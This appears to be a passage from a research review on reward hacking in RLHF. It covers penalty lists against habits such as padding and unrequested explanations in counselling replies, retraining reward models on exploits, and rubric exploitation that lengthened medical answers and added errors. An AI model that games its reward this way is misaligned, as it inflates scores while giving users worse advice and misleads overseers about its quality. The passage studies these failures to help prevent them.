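The researchers also tried training on longer conversations, in which the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated client. The reward model now received the policy's earlier replies as input, so it might have given repetitive replies lower scores. Without penalties, the benchmark score still rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising.

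### Which penalties could be retired

Dynalize accepted 20 penalties in counselling. The most common habits became rarer but never disappeared, so their penalties stayed to the end. They include telling clients what they have realised before they say so, asking several questions at once, and opening with filler. Rarer habits vanished within a few steps, and Dynalize retired the penalties for them. Five of these arrived after step 150:

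- inserting asides between dashes in nearly every clause
- explaining at length why a technique works
- promising that an exercise won't be a burden
- introducing a technique with a lecture on its mechanism
- reassuring clients repeatedly that they need not do it perfectly

Because the common habits persisted, the list tended to grow.

Retiring a penalty doesn't remove the incentive behind the habit. The habit may also be absent by chance from the outputs checked before retirement. If the check covers only the 32 outputs that the proposer reads, a habit found in 5 percent of replies has about a one in five chance of being missed. Dynalize had to add the creative-writing penalty for excessive length twice, and between those two additions it added a closely related penalty for length with a repetitive plot.

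Many of the counselling penalties may share a cause. At least 12 of the 20 descriptions are about added length. Five are about explanations the client didn't ask for, and these penalties were added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177 despite the check for duplicates. If all five were active at once, one unwanted explanation could be penalised 2.5 points. If the earlier ones had lapsed, the behaviour had returned. In the rule systems of Liu and colleagues, old exploits also persisted after being patched.

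The most likely shared cause is a reward model that overrates long, explanatory replies. If so, a single length correction might have replaced several penalties, but Baldo and colleagues did not test one. The descriptions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the proposer's instructions listed length inflation as the first example.

These lists expose faults in the reward model, but only those the proposer detects. The proposer can only detect habits that have already appeared in the outputs.

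### Retraining the reward model on its own exploits

The researchers then used the penalties to try to fix the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs from outputs produced during training. The preferred reply in each pair triggered no penalties and had a reward model score above the 75th percentile. The rejected reply answered the same prompt and triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original set of about 30,000, trained a new reward model, and used it to train a new policy.

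The new reward model was 78.61 percent accurate on the test set, compared with 78.48 percent for the old one. The policy exploited the new model too. MindEval scores rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Running Dynalize with the new reward model prevented much of the damage and produced 15 penalties, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the first set.

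Some of the 15 penalties are clearly new. One penalises replies as short as "Night.", whereas the problem in the first run was padding, so the added pairs may have taught the reward model to favour brevity too much. But at least six of the 15 closely resemble earlier penalties. "Stacked multi-part questions" has the same name as before, and others cover restating the client's words, explaining the clinical rationale and offering a choice of answers.

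The result fits the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument, though here the policy found another exploit even after the designers changed the reward model itself. It is less clear whether the retraining fixed the old exploits. The paper doesn't report the new reward model's accuracy on pairs like those added to its training data, and the ordinary test set may contain few of them. The researchers' choice of pairs may also have made the retraining less effective, because the old reward model already gave the preferred replies high scores and so may already have ranked many of the pairs correctly.

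Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, had more success with pairs that the old reward model got wrong. They trained a separate policy to find replies that that model scored highly but a second reward model scored very low. Some of these replies had gibberish in the middle, and others had no punctuation. The researchers added about 1,000 such replies to the training data as the rejected half of new pairs, then repeated the process on the new reward model. Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as usual.

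Accuracy on a standard benchmark rose only from 83.29 to 83.99 percent in that project, so a flat test score is weak evidence of whether a repair has made a reward model harder to exploit. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the final policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety. The 15,000 pairs in the counselling study made up a third of the new training data and may have had the same problem. The adversarial method also takes about three times as much computing time as ordinary RLHF.

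Repairing the reward model repeatedly seems to work better than repairing it once. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) collected new preferences on the latest policy's outputs, retrained the reward model and trained the policy again, for four rounds. The policy exploited the reward model less with each round, though most versions improved little after the third and none stopped exploiting it entirely. The best version kept all the old preference data and restarted the policy from its original state each round. Policies that continued training after learning to exploit the reward model had trouble recovering. The models were small, with at most 410 million parameters, and the preferences came from a larger reward model instead of human raters.

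Rubrics show a similar pattern. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), an adversary searched for answers that scored higher on the rubric than an honest answer, and a repair step then rewrote the rubric. After the first repair, the adversary found another exploit in 247 of 293 cases. Adding these repair rounds still raised accuracy from 0.506 to 0.533.

The counselling study therefore shows that a growing list of penalties can outperform an unguarded reward model, and that one attempt to repair the reward model did not make the list unnecessary. It does not show that repair is futile, because the researchers retrained only one private reward model, once, for one task. The main comparison also rests on a single run per condition.

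The 200-step runs were also too short to show when new penalties would stop being needed. Dynalize was still adding them at step 187 in counselling and step 180 in creative writing. Repaired rewards can also stop working when training runs longer. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on their repaired rewards, the results were close to optimal in three simulated tasks, but in one of them, blood glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when training ran for much longer than it had during the repair.

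### When a rubric mostly rewards what is present

A reward can also fail because it contains too few penalties. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical questions, with a separate rubric for each question. The training judge was fairly reliable, agreeing with a panel of three stronger models on about 92 percent of criteria. They then used that panel to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, once with the rubrics and once without them.

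The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when it did not. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without using the rubrics.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
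| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This is pure rubric exploitation, because most of the extra credit was legitimate under the rubric as written. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as listing three symptoms or advising the reader to see a doctor, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while criteria that require the absence of something, such as false statements, carried 8.6 percent. A longer answer can meet more of the first kind, and average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Each extra claim is another chance to be wrong, but mistakes have little effect on the score.

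Presence criteria affected the rubric score much more than absence criteria did. During training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, adding about 13.4 points out of 100 to the score. The share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent, lowering the score by about 0.2 points. Even if the model had broken every absence criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points.

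Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, since they did not train a model on a rubric with more weight on absence, and they trained only once in each setting. The size of the panel's preference for the original model also depends partly on the judges' instructions. The prompt for judging without a rubric said that a long answer with several errors should score below a short, accurate one. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer that training produced.

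Adding more guards would be sensible here, because a good answer has to meet the missing criteria. *DR Tulu* (2025) gives a small example of doing this during training. Its rubrics change as the policy changes, and in a demonstration with one prompt asking for a survey paper, they gained criteria against irrelevant Python code. The policy then produced less code than it did under a fixed rubric. However, nobody can list every way an answer might mislead, even though a rubric can list the facts it should contain.

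### Hiding criteria instead of adding them

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, interpret rubric exploitation as overfitting to one fixed estimate of what makes a good answer. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting in neural networks, switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't depend on any one of them. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, apply the same idea to the reward by hiding a random 30 to 50 percent of each rubric's criteria at each training step, always leaving at least three. They score all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that the scores are comparable.

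Hiding criteria changes how reliable the reward is, but not which answers score higher on average. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50 percent chance of being hidden, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead disappears half the time, and the second's only one time in 16. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a noisier reward than a broad improvement does. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

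They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and used a stronger judge to score them on separate benchmarks. For the largest model, hiding half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 on hard medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 on research questions. The best scores during training hardly changed, so the benefit came from a smaller decline afterwards. On the research questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak when no criteria were hidden and 16.4 points when some were. In the medical tests, hiding 60 percent of the criteria was slightly worse than hiding none, perhaps because too few remained to describe a good answer.

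Duplicate criteria weaken the method because if two criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50 percent chance of being hidden, both are hidden only a quarter of the time. A variant that groups similar criteria and hides them together raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Nearly all these results come from single runs.

Dropout needs no proposer and no growing list, but it leaves the rubric's faults in place. If a rubric has no criterion against false claims, hiding other criteria doesn't add one. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that dropout leaves these faults and argues for repairing them before training. The stronger judge in the dropout experiments also scored answers against written criteria, so nobody has yet tested whether judges without a rubric would prefer the results.
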